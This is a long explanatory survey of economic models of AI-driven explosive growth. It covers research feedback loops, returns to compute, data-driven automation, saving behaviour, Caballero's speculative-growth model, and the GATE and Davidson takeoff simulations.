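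Davidson and colleagues, whose paper defines explosive growth as acceleration, extend this method to a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, as when better chips let software researchers run more experiments. The table becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every stock that can accumulate, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds one. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a technological loop, which runs from one research sector to another, from an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Automating research strengthens both. The condition for acceleration is met if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

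In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research produces a singularity within six years, even with only 5% automation in the other sectors. A small contribution from the rest of the economy can matter this much because the condition for accelerating growth is a threshold. If software research alone brings the eigenvalue close to one, a little automation elsewhere raises it above one.

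That also makes the six-year figure sensitive to small errors in the strength of the feedback loops. Software efficiency triples roughly every year according to one estimate, a continuous growth rate of about 110%. If the whole network behaved like the single equation above and started at that rate, a singularity after six years would correspond to a feedback exponent of only 0.15. If the exponent were 0.1 lower, the singularity would come after about 18 years, and if it were slightly more than 0.15 lower, there would be no singularity. Economists do not know these elasticities nearly that precisely.

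The simulation takes the degree of automation as an input, so it cannot predict when software research will be fully automated. A singularity also requires that the loops stay strong as technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues explain why a real acceleration might be brief. Some algorithms are already near their maximum efficiency, and one that runs at 50% of its maximum can only double its efficiency. AI may also improve just one part of a process. If two steps each use half of the compute, reducing one step's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further gains must come from the other step.

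Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This would require much faster automation than in the past.

### Three channels and the one that has numbers

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI development itself. AI capability depends on algorithms, training compute and data. Research depends on people, on AI systems, and on compute for running those systems and for experiments. They assume that investment in compute and data rises one for one with output, where output can mean either national income or the revenue of a single developer. Progress then accelerates without help from outside if the contributions of three channels add up to more than one:

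- the research channel, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms, which make AI more capable
- an economic channel through training, in which more capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data
- an economic channel through research, in which the extra output pays for experiments and for running AI researchers

The training channel alone can be enough to accelerate growth, even if algorithms don't improve. If AI doesn't affect output, both economic channels disappear and only the research channel remains.

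Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the research channel, partly for simplicity. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Quantifying the full condition would require five more elasticities, including the effect of AI capability on output, for which they find little direct evidence.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the return to research at one, so doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles research effort, which requires each point to raise research effort by about 15%.

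To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that a model from this period made them four times as productive, while studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by less than half.

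The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. But the 9% is an average over a period when the gains were probably increasing. If the last eight of the sixteen points had produced the whole gain, each of those eight would be worth 19%, above the 15% threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The 15% figure is based on efficiency tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the entire process of developing a model. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to 7%, so 9% would be enough. A lower estimate of 2.5-fold raises it to 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding rose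 a hundredfold within six months. If effort is growing faster, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher.

Their numbers also give a rough estimate of how much the economic channels would have to add. At 9% a point, the research channel supplies about 0.6 of the 1.0 needed. The training channel could supply the missing 0.4 if each point of capability raised output by 6% or 7%. National income falls far short of this today, since it would have had to nearly triple over the same 16 points. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

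For a single developer, by contrast, revenue has grown by at least as much as the calculation requires, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year and more than a year separates the two Claude models. This does not prove that a developer has passed the threshold, because part of the increase comes from sales efforts and from customers who were slow to adopt earlier models, and investors still pay for much of the compute. Developers also compete for the same chips, so they cannot all expand as cheaply as one of them could. Even so, the calculation makes it risky to infer from the research channel alone that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

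*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI might become much better at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, without improving much at the broader work that customers pay for. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate but revenue growth would not, so the economic channels linking research to reinvestment would stay weak.

Compute can also limit the gains from research if new algorithms help only at large scale. The appendix describes an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. In that case research could not get far ahead of reinvestment, and the slower economic loop would determine how fast capability grows.

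### Training once and running many copies

AI may also have increasing returns to compute even without new ideas. A developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies. Epoch AI argues that doubling the number of chips more than doubles output, because the owner can run twice as many copies and also train a better model with twice the compute.

The argument rests on two assumptions. First, a given model's output is proportional to I, the compute used to run it. Second, multiplying the training compute, T, by ten divides the compute needed to run a model for the same result by 10^c. Output is then proportional to I·T^c. Epoch AI estimates that c is around one, with substantial uncertainty. If c is one, doubling both I and T quadruples output.

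Epoch AI illustrates the consequences with an economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all output consists of new chips. Half of the chips train models and half run them, so with c = 1 the stock K and the running total of training compute T follow

dK/dt = ½·K·T and dT/dt = ½·K

If K and T both start at one, the stock initially grows by 50% per unit of time. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2. The solution reaches infinity after π (about 3.14) units of time.

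Epoch AI informally explains the acceleration by saying that whenever K doubles, T also doubles and the growth rate increases by a factor of 2^c. The effect in the equations is weaker because training compute accumulates over time and lags behind a rapidly growing stock of chips. Once both are large, K is proportional to T², so doubling the chips raises T, and therefore the growth rate, by only about 41%, which corresponds to ω = 0.5 in the formula above.

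The increasing returns cannot last forever. Developers can typically trade training compute for running compute over a range of only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that the argument still works if the ratio between the two stays within fixed bounds. But every task needs some minimum amount of computation, and beyond a certain size more training adds nothing useful. Nobody knows how many doublings with increasing returns are possible before these limits are reached.

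The example also leaves out depreciation and assumes stable prices. The price assumption matters more for a company that wants to reinvest its revenue. If a developer doubles its chips and produces four times as much, but the price of that output halves, revenue only doubles. Revenue per chip stays the same, and the increasing returns go to customers as lower prices.

### Data from production

Production may also generate the data that AI needs to improve. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, study an economy in which every task, including those done by people, generates data as a by-product. The data make capital more productive at that task, with diminishing returns. Firms automate a task when capital can do it more cheaply than a worker, so workers generate data that helps to automate their own tasks.

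If the capital stock is fixed, data-driven automation is slow in the long run. The share of tasks that people perform falls as a power of time, and in numerical examples automation advances roughly with the logarithm of time. At that pace, if the automated share rose ten percentage points between year 1 and year 10, it would take until year 100 to rise another ten. Data-driven automation therefore cannot cause a lasting acceleration without new chips and machines.

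Farboodi and colleagues prove that if households can save and invest, however, there is an optimal path on which output becomes infinite and automation complete at a finite date. They explain this result with the equation Y = A·K, in which the productivity of capital, A, rises with output as Y^ω. The result requires both capital and data. Capital raises output, output generates data, and data make further capital more productive.

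The theorem holds even if data have steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. It also holds if tasks are complements. A few human tasks can then hold back the whole economy, but only until they are automated, and every task can eventually be automated with enough data. William Nordhaus's earlier model also ends in a singularity, but it requires capital and labour to be substitutes from the start, and the productivity of capital rises for reasons outside the model.

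A singularity at a finite date can still be very distant. If an economy is already fully automated and growing by 3% a year, with negligible depreciation, and doubling the stock of data makes capital 7% more productive, then ω is about 0.09 and the singularity is roughly 370 years away. If doubling the data doubles capital's productivity, it is 67 years away. *Data-Driven Automation* does not estimate which case is closer to reality.

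The theorem also assumes that data never lose their value, but some records, such as prices or customer habits, go out of date. The version with saving treats all tasks as alike. Farboodi and colleagues find that when capital is fixed and tasks are unequal, capital can concentrate on the tasks that already have plenty of data, leaving others to people indefinitely. This happens when tasks are easy to substitute for one another and data from one task are of no use in another. Even when data are useful across tasks, strong feedback within a core such as software can delay automation elsewhere by drawing capital to the core.

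### The length of each round

All the singularities in this section come from equations in which output becomes new input instantly, but in practice each round of reinvestment takes time. Ord calls the time one round of a feedback loop takes its generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so output stays finite however much each round adds.

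A singularity requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and those computers then run the researchers twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. If the length of the nth round is proportional to 1/n, the rounds shorten too slowly for a singularity.

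Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from equations with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use. Growth still accelerates without limit and in the long run follows a double exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Ord considers this the normal outcome for feedback loops in AI. This outcome is even more likely for reinvestment in hardware, because someone has to make the chips and build the data centre before the next round can begin.

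A delay in reinvestment prevents output from becoming infinite, but growth can still be explosive. If the economy in the table above can reinvest only once a year, its output after ten years is 3.4 times the original level instead of 4 times. After 20 years, when output would be infinite with continuous reinvestment, it is 53 times the original level and grows another 73% over the next year. Annual growth passes 30% in the sixteenth year instead of the thirteenth.

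## Theory of how much output would be saved

Most of the calculations so far assumed a value for s, the share of output that an economy reinvests. Solow's model also fixes s, so households save the same share of income whatever return they earn. A fixed rate keeps the algebra simple and lets Erdil and Besiroglu work out how much saving explosive growth would require, but they cannot use it to determine whether people would save that much. Models that build on Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) treat saving as a choice between consuming now and consuming more later. GATE is one of these models, with one planner choosing for the whole economy.

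### Choosing between consumption now and later

In an AK economy, a dollar saved earns a yearly return of A − δ, its yield minus depreciation. Whether a household finds that return worth waiting for depends on its impatience, ρ, which is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future, and its dislike of uneven consumption, θ. The higher θ is, the faster an extra dollar loses value to the household as it gets richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to it if θ = 1, a quarter as much if θ = 2 and a sixteenth as much if θ = 4.

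Suppose the household's consumption grows at rate g. The value of an extra dollar then falls at rate θg because the household is getting richer, and at rate ρ because it is impatient. If the return A − δ is higher than θg + ρ, the household gains by saving more today, which makes its consumption start lower and grow faster. If the return is lower, the household gains by consuming more today. It has no reason to change its plan when the two are equal, which gives

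g = (A − δ − ρ)/θ

Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly, the household would eventually run out of capital, and if it grew faster, the household would pile up wealth that it never used. The identity for the stock says that capital grows at s·A − δ, so

s = (g + δ)/A

The table applies these formulas with 20% depreciation and 2% impatience, at yields of $0.60 and $1.20 per dollar of capital.

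| θ | Growth at A = 0.6 | Share saved | Growth at A = 1.2 | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 19% | 65% | 49% | 58% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 49% | 24.5% | 37% |

The same technology therefore produces growth of 38% or 9.5% a year, depending only on preferences. At the lower yield, growth reaches 30% only if θ is below about 1.3, and the economy then saves 83% of its output. Macroeconomic models often set θ between one and two, while asset-pricing models often require higher values, so the choice of θ can determine whether a simulation produces explosive growth.

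The household in the first row, with θ = 1, is extremely patient. It consumes about $3 of every $100 of output, while the household with θ = 4 consumes $51. With continuous compounding, the first household takes almost ten years to catch up with the second one's consumption. If θ is below 0.95, the formula gives a saving rate above 100%. The household then has no best plan, because it could always do better by putting off consumption a little longer.

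### High returns and expected wealth

A higher yield makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the household richer in future, which is a reason to consume more now. At θ = 2, doubling the yield raises yearly consumption per dollar of capital from 21 to 51 cents and growth from 19% to 49%. If the household kept saving 65% of output, growth would rise to 58%, so a model with fixed saving overstates the effect of better technology on growth in this case.

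Part of the fall in the share saved comes from depreciation. Replacing old equipment takes a third of output at the lower yield but only a sixth at the higher one. Of the output left after replacement, the household with θ = 2 saves 47.5% at the lower yield and 49% at the higher one, so the two opposing forces almost cancel. The share saved after depreciation never exceeds 1/θ, however high the return, so a household with θ = 4 always consumes at least three quarters of its income after depreciation.

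People who expect a takeoff may also want to spend before it arrives. Suppose a household with θ = 2 expects to consume ten times as much in ten years. An extra dollar will then be worth a hundredth as much to it as a dollar today, so saving is worthwhile only if money grows a hundredfold over the decade, or 58% a year, even before allowing for impatience. With θ = 1, a tenfold return, or 26% a year, would be enough. The world as a whole cannot borrow against its future, so interest rates would have to rise until people were willing to save, which is why economists look to interest rates for signs that investors expect a takeoff.

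People who do not expect to share in the gains, such as workers who think AI will cut their wages, have good reason to save now. If consumers run short of worthwhile things to buy, as Erdil and Besiroglu worry they might, the effect is like that of a high θ, because extra consumption in a rich future becomes less valuable. Some people may keep accumulating wealth anyway, for security or status, or to leave to their children.

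### Owners, workers and taxes

The formula treats everyone as an owner of capital, but many people live mainly on wages and save little. AI could raise national saving by moving income from these people to capital owners. Suppose owners save half of their income and workers save 5% of theirs. If 40% of income goes to owners, the country saves 23% of its income. If AI raises the owners' share to 90%, the country saves 45.5%, even though each group saves at the same rate as before.

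Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model on this difference. He follows work by the economist Ludwig Straub in which richer households spend a smaller part of each extra dollar. In the May 2026 version, Caballero makes owners' consumption proportional to their wealth raised to a power below one. If that power were 0.5, a hundred people with $1 million each would together consume ten times as much as one person with $100 million. Spreading the ownership of compute widely would then reduce saving and slow reinvestment.

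That conclusion depends on why the rich save more. If wealth itself makes people save more, broad ownership lowers national saving. If thrifty people tend to become rich, giving capital to less thrifty people also lowers it, but making someone richer does not make them thriftier. If everyone has the same ρ and θ and lives on capital income, the AK formula gives the same saving rate at every level of wealth, so ownership of the compute does not affect national saving.

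Taxes can reduce saving by lowering the return that owners receive. With A = 0.6 and θ = 2, a 30% tax on income after depreciation cuts the return from 40% to 28%. If the government gives the revenue to people who spend it, growth drops from 19% to 13% a year and saving from 65% to 55% of output. But if owners could deduct the full cost of new chips immediately, the rate of return would not change, because the government would in effect pay 30% of the cost and take 30% of the proceeds. A constant tax on consumption would not discourage saving in this model either, because it makes consumption equally expensive now and later.

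The government could also invest the revenue from the 30% tax in compute. Total capital would then at first grow by 25% a year, faster than without the tax, and saving would be 75% of output. This assumes that private owners do not spend more because they expect payouts from the public fund. Public ownership could therefore speed up or slow reinvestment, depending on how much of the return the government pays out.

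In Caballero's May version, government deficits absorb saving that would otherwise finance AI capital, so owners demand a higher return to hold that capital. Higher borrowing costs for the firms that build data centres also raise the required return in the model. If AI equipment becomes obsolete faster, it has to earn more each year to be worth owning.

### Caballero's model of speculative growth

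Caballero asks whether saving by capital owners could sustain an economy with widespread AI, and how the economy might get there. His model uses the same technology as the AK derivation, except that firms can use only a limited amount of AI capital. He attributes the limit to data, power, supporting infrastructure and organisations' ability to absorb AI.

As the economy accumulates capital, the return on it goes through three phases. When capital is scarce, firms use no AI and the return falls in the usual way. Once wages are high enough to make AI worth using, firms add AI labour in step with ordinary equipment, and the return stays flat. When AI reaches its capacity limit, the return falls again.

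Owners in the model value wealth for its own sake, in addition to what they can buy with it. If W is their wealth and m is the strength of this motive (Caballero calls it θ), the return they require to hold their wealth constant is

R = ρ/(1 + m·W)

Without the motive, owners would require a return of ρ at every level of wealth, and the economy would normally have only one long-run state. The motive makes the required return fall as owners get richer. In the flat phase, the return on capital stays constant while the required return keeps falling. The economy can therefore settle in a low-capital state without AI or in a high-capital state in which AI has reached its limit. It can move up to the high state if its capital exceeds a threshold between the two, but falls back to the low state if its capital is below that threshold.

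#### Getting from one state to the other

In the first version of the paper, published in January 2026, Caballero describes the move from the lower state to the higher one as fragile but rational. If investors share an optimistic view, share prices jump, firms invest more, and the resulting growth justifies the prices. If investors lose confidence, prices fall, investment collapses, and the shrinking capital stock justifies their pessimism. The May version keeps this account. Caballero calls both versions a "possibility argument" and does not claim that current valuations fit the model.

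In the June version, Caballero instead concludes that rational investors who start in the low state stay there, even though the high state exists. The January and May versions use an approximate rule for owners' consumption during the transition, whereas the June version derives that consumption from their budget, which leaves no rational path between the two states. Investors now reach the high state only if they overestimate the return on capital for a time. Caballero attributes this error to extrapolation, in which investors estimate the return from noisy evidence and price assets as if their latest estimate would hold forever.

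The July version keeps the June result but describes the error as excessive initial optimism, which investors correct as evidence comes in. If x0 is the initial overestimate and h the initial speed of learning, the overestimate after t years is

x = x0/(1 + h·t)

With h = 0.25, optimism halves in four years and takes another eight to halve again. The boom succeeds if capital passes the threshold before optimism becomes too weak to support the investment. Share prices still fall back, but the capital remains. If investors learn AI's true returns too quickly, prices crash and the economy slowly returns to the low state instead of reaching a richer one.

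#### How much the model can explain

The two states are fairly close in the June version's numerical example. Solving the model with Caballero's illustrative parameters gives a high state with 31% more capital, 10% more output and 3% higher wages than the low state. The threshold between them is 11% above the low state's capital stock. According to a formula in the July version, investors would have to overestimate the return by at least 0.3 percentage points to start the move from the low state to the high one, and by more in practice because their optimism fades.

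The example also depends on a narrow range of conditions. If each unit of AI capital did about 3.5% more work, the low state would disappear and the economy would adopt AI without a boom. The high state would disappear if each unit did about 5% less work, or if deficits or borrowing costs raised the required return by 0.2 percentage points. A higher capacity limit for AI would allow the high state to exist with less productive AI, but it would not change how productive AI must be for the low state to disappear. The result that rational investors cannot leave the low state also relies on assumptions about the model's overall behaviour that Caballero checks only for his numerical example.

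Growth stops in both states because Caballero leaves out technological progress and limits the use of AI. In the model, an investment boom could therefore raise output permanently, but it would not lead to explosive growth. Without the capacity limit, returns would stay flat however much capital the economy accumulated, and the economy would have no high state to settle in.

In Caballero's model, wages never fall below their starting level, even if the boom fails, although workers' share of output declines when firms adopt AI. Wages fell from $108,000 to $44,000 in the earlier AK example, where AI arrived at a price far below the cost of a worker. In Caballero's model, firms start using AI only when accumulated capital has raised wages to match the cost of AI. His wage result depends on that gradual start.

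### Saving rates on record

China is the largest economy to have saved about half of its output. Its saving peaked at 51.3% of gross domestic product in 2008 and averaged 41.8% from 1982 to 2023, according to World Bank data reproduced in TheGlobalEconomy's *China*. The average across 140 countries is 23%. An older edition of the data in IndexMundi's *China* puts the 2008 peak at 51.8%. A separate series in CEIC's *China Variação da Poupança Bruta* peaks at 50.1% in 2010 and gives 43.4% for 2024. Some small or oil-rich countries have also reported very high rates, but they are weaker precedents for a large economy that has to build most of its own capital.

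These rates are gross, so they include the replacement of worn-out capital and are comparable with s. The table shows what they would mean for an AK economy with 20% depreciation.

| Saving rate | Example | Growth at A = 0.6 | Yield needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Average of 140 countries | −6% | $2.17 |
| 42% | China's average, 1982–2023 | 5% | $1.20 |
| 51% | China's peak, 2008 | 11% | $0.98 |
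| 65% | Household with θ = 2 | 19% | $0.77 |
| 97% | Household with θ = 1 | 38% | $0.52 |

At a yield of $0.60, even China's highest saving rate would not produce explosive growth, and the average country could not maintain its capital stock. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth requires saving 20% or 40% of output for a $15,000 AI worker, depending on depreciation, and countries have saved at both rates before. Adding a robot for each worker raises the required rate to 83%, far above China's highest.

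China's record shows that a large economy can save more than 40% of its output for decades, but households may not have wanted to save that much, because national saving also includes firms' retained profits and the government's surplus. According to IndexMundi, China's domestic saving was 37% of output in 1960, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and only 15% two years later. The 1960 figure reflects the state's control over resources far more than households' choices.

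China's saving rate also took 25 years to reach its peak, rising from 33% in 1983 to 51% in 2008. Because the economy was growing quickly, consumption could rise at the same time. If a country with average saving moved to China's peak rate at once, its consumption would fall by more than a third and take about four years to recover at the 11% growth in the table.

Only part of national saving could go to compute, since saving also pays for housing and roads. The historical peak is a weak guide to what people would save in an economy like the one in the table, because savers in a large economy have never earned 40% a year after depreciation.

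## Simulations that let AI investment respond to AI output

The formulas so far mostly treat saving, automation and research separately. Simulations combine them. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, an early and detailed attempt, fixes in advance how quickly AI spending rises, whereas GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, lets a planner choose that spending.

### Davidson's schedule for AI spending

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He assumes that AI's abilities depend on the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of the money spent on the run, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of the software. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms,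 10^32 operations would be enough to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 would be enough for all of them, so effective compute has to rise ten-thousandfold.

Spending speeds up at a moment Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks and investors notice its potential.

| Quantity | Growth after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI compute | Doubles every 3 years | – |
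| Share of the world's AI compute used in the largest training run | Triples every year | – |
| Spending on the largest training run | Product of the two rows above | About 1% of world output |
| Hardware research | 17% a year (4% before) | 1% of world output |
| Software research | 25% a year (20% before) | – |
| Share of the world's compute running AI that does software research | Rises quickly | About 20% |

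Davidson also gives the growth in the second row as 72% a year. He says his rates compound continuously, which would make this closer to a doubling than a tripling each year. He based the rates on precedents such as semiconductor sales, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after 1945. He does not model where the money comes from, which could be developers' reinvested revenue or outside money attracted by impressive demonstrations.

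Training spending is a share of world output, so it grows faster when output does. If world growth rises from 3% to 7%, growth in training spending rises by four percentage points, a modest addition to the 22% a year or more that the schedule already provides. Output would matter more once spending reached its ceiling, but starting from $200 billion, training runs that doubled in cost every three years would take about eight years to reach 1% of world output if output grew by 3% a year. In most of Davidson's simulations, AI can do all cognitive tasks before then, so the schedule determines most of the investment.

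Automated research contributes much more. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, so AI can do part of the research as well as part of ordinary work. In Davidson's best-guess case, the ten-thousandfold increase takes about 12 years without automation and about five with it. When he draws the uncertain parameters at random, the median time from 20% to full automation is 2.9 years, and 80% of the results lie between 0.8 and 12.5 years. These times leave out most delays in deploying AI.

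GATE replaced the spending schedule with a choice that depends on what the investment will yield. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, thought it was better than earlier models at representing how automation earns money and how that money pays for chip factories. GATE also makes rapid expansion of compute very expensive. But it leaves out productivity growth outside AI and AI systems that do research, both of which Davidson included. The 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues develops the modeling of AI systems that do research.

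### What GATE's planner decides

GATE starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and $450 trillion of ordinary capital. A single planner divides output at every moment among consumption, compute hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also splits compute between training and running AI, and decides which tasks people do.

The planner maximizes the lifetime utility of a representative household with θ = 1.45 and impatience of 5% a year. According to the saving formula in the previous section, this household will let its consumption grow by 30% a year only if the return on investment is about 43%. The required return would be 31% at θ = 1 and 57% at θ = 2.

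Investment adds to effective compute, C, according to

yearly change in C = g·C − δ·C + I·H·S

where S is the efficiency of software, g its growth rate, H the computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year, and I the value of the hardware bought. The first term covers the whole stock, because better software improves every chip already installed. Better hardware appears only in the last term, because it improves only new purchases. The economist Ben Golub, another reviewer, considered this distinction critical and knew of no earlier model that made it.

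Epoch AI sets the depreciation rate δ at 30% a year, based on how long graphics chips lasted in the Titan supercomputer, and initial software growth at 70% a year. Effective compute would therefore grow by 40% a year at first, even if nobody bought new chips.

Hardware and software efficiency follow the research equation from the section on accelerating growth, with money in place of researchers. The returns to research are 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Both exceed one, so progress would accelerate if it had no limits. GATE caps improvement at a factor of 100,000 for hardware and 10,000 for software, and progress slows as efficiency rises toward these caps. When software is a hundred times as efficient as in 2025, which is halfway to its cap on a logarithmic scale, the same research effort produces half the growth it would without a cap.

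### The price of expanding quickly

Economists often assume that the extra cost of expanding a capital stock rises with the square of investment. GATE uses this quadratic form for ordinary capital:

total cost = I + a·I²/(2K)

Here K is the existing stock, I the amount added, and *a* a timescale of one year. Spending as much as the whole stock is worth in one year would add 73% to it, with adjustment costs absorbing the other 27%. (Epoch AI's documentation puts the loss in this case at about 70%, which does not match the equation.)

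For compute, Epoch AI assumes a steeper curve because chip production depends on specialised machines and materials, and a new factory takes around two years to build. If V is the value of the existing compute at current prices, the cost is

total cost = V/(χ·a) × [(1 + a·I/V)^χ − 1]

with *a* at two years. The exponent χ is 4 by default, and Epoch AI considers values from 3 to 5 plausible. The table shows the average price of new capital as a multiple of its price without adjustment costs.

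| Purchases in a year as a share of the stock | Ordinary capital | Compute, χ = 3 | Compute, χ = 4 | Compute, χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |
| 200% | 2 | 10 | 39 | 156 |

Replacements count as purchases, so even keeping the compute stock constant means paying 2.3 times the normal price for compute at χ = 4. Growing the stock by 50% a year after depreciation requires purchases equal to 80% of the stock, at seven times the normal price. This is a much harsher assumption than the constant price of compute in the simple reinvestment loop.

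### From compute to automated tasks

In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train the largest model. The share starts at about 10% and stays there until training compute reaches a threshold. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 operations, measured with 2025 software. With the default threshold, every tenfold increase in compute lets AI do roughly another 15% of all tasks.

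Using more compute to run a model can partly make up for less training. A model can use at most 100,000 times its usual running compute, which is worth about a 300-fold increase in training.

The cost of running AI also rises with the difficulty of the task. GATE measures AI labour in "digital workers", each equivalent to one person at a given task. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. In 2025, a dollar of hardware performs about 10^18 operations a year. Leaving out adjustment costs, a digital worker requires about $32 of hardware for a task of middling difficulty and $1 million for the hardest one. If AI has too little training for a task and can do it only by using extra computation, the cost can be up to 100,000 times higher, but it falls as training catches up. AI labour can thus become extremely plentiful at easier tasks long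 before AI can do the hardest ones.

Golub objected to calling this an accumulation of labour. AI model instances start and stop as needed, and only algorithms and the physical capital that runs them accumulate.

Human and AI labour at each task then combine into total labour, T, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between tasks. Output is

Y = T^0.65 × K^0.35

GATE's default version holds all other technology constant and assumes that natural resources do not limit output. Once AI can do every task, T grows in proportion to the compute used to run AI. Reinvestment can then increase both T and K, and growth in GATE approaches the AK growth described earlier. As hardware and software near their limits, the price of effective compute stops falling and the growth rate levels off. A limit on how much heat computers can release would eventually end this growth.

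### The default run

Potlogea and Ho report the results partly by date and partly by the share of tasks AI can do. The right-hand column of the table shows GATE B, a more cautious run in which investors are uncertain about AI, research has a lower return, and displaced workers cannot change tasks.

| Point in the simulation | Default run | GATE B |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in 2025 | $25 trillion, or 24% of world output | About 15% of world output* |
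| Growth of world output in 2027 | 23% | – |
| Growth with 30% of tasks automated | Above 20% | – |
| Growth with 40% of tasks automated | – | 12% |
| Growth with 50–70% of tasks automated | Passes 30% | – |
| Growth near full automation | Explosive | Explosive |

*Without the restriction on displaced workers.

When it released the model, Epoch AI estimated that growth during the period of automation would be two to twenty times the usual 3% a year, depending on the assumptions. Even under conservative assumptions, the world could accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In the model, investment rises before output because the planner moves money from ordinary capital into compute years before the compute produces much.

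The $25 trillion would buy little hardware. GATE assigns 10^28 operations a year to running AI at the start of 2025, which would take about $10 billion of equipment at the default price. If that were the whole stock and all $25 trillion went into expanding it, the adjustment-cost formula implies that the money would buy compute that normally costs about $54 billion. At χ = 3 that figure would be about $118 billion, and at χ = 5 it would be $33 billion. The investment figure therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost of expanding at rates no chip industry has ever attempted.

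### Why growth rises so early

Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth could exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. The formula for disappearing human tasks, from the section on growth theory, explains much of this. With an elasticity of 0.6, plentiful AI labour and enough ordinary capital, output grows by 20% a year if AI takes over about 7% of the remaining tasks annually. When 70% of tasks remain, that is about 5% of all tasks each year. Under GATE's automation function, effective training compute only has to double every year to automate tasks at this pace. Epoch AI extrapolated a trend of about 3.2-fold growth a year when choosing the default values.

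Growth of 20% thus comes from how fast automation advances, not from its having reached 30%. If automation stopped at 30%, output in GATE would eventually grow only as fast as the population, at 0.25% a year.

The same calculation shows why, as Potlogea and Ho report, growth usually accelerates even when tasks are much harder to substitute for one another. At the lowest elasticity Epoch AI considers, about 0.17, AI would have to automate 14% of the remaining tasks each year for output to grow by 20%. To achieve this, effective training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year. That is faster than the trend Epoch AI used, but a planner who devotes a fifth of world output to AI might well achieve it. Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3 is within Epoch AI's range. They differ more from Epoch AI on how quickly AI automates tasks, since they start from the much slower historical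 rate.

### Which assumptions change the result

According to Epoch AI, the parameters that matter most are the compute required for full automation, the range of compute over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research.

The first parameter is extremely uncertain. Epoch AI considers values between 10^33 and 10^41 operations. Its default of 10^36.5 comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with the computation performed by human brains and by evolution. If effective training compute grew 3.2-fold a year, it would take 16 years to go from the bottom of that range to the top. The second parameter determines how gradually tasks are automated. Within Epoch AI's range, a tenfold increase in compute automates between about 10% and 21% of all tasks.

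This list omits the household's preferences, although changing θ moved growth between 9.5% and 38% in the AK example of the previous section. A likely reason is that in GATE, early investment brings forward the automation of most human work. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total wages at about $50 trillion a year, so even $25 trillion could be worth spending to reach full automation sooner. When an investment pays that well, raising the required return from 43% to 57% may not change the decision much. A higher required return should matter more after full automation, when the economy resembles the AK example.

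Potlogea and Ho tested three changes intended to make the results less extreme.

The first is a research "wedge", which represents the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. Setting it to ten made the planner's research budget count for only a tenth of its true size, yet initial AI investment barely changed. In GATE, the growth that research produces is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.14, so dividing the spending by ten reduces that growth by only 28%. The wedge also does not affect chip purchases, which account for most of the spending in the reinvestment loop.

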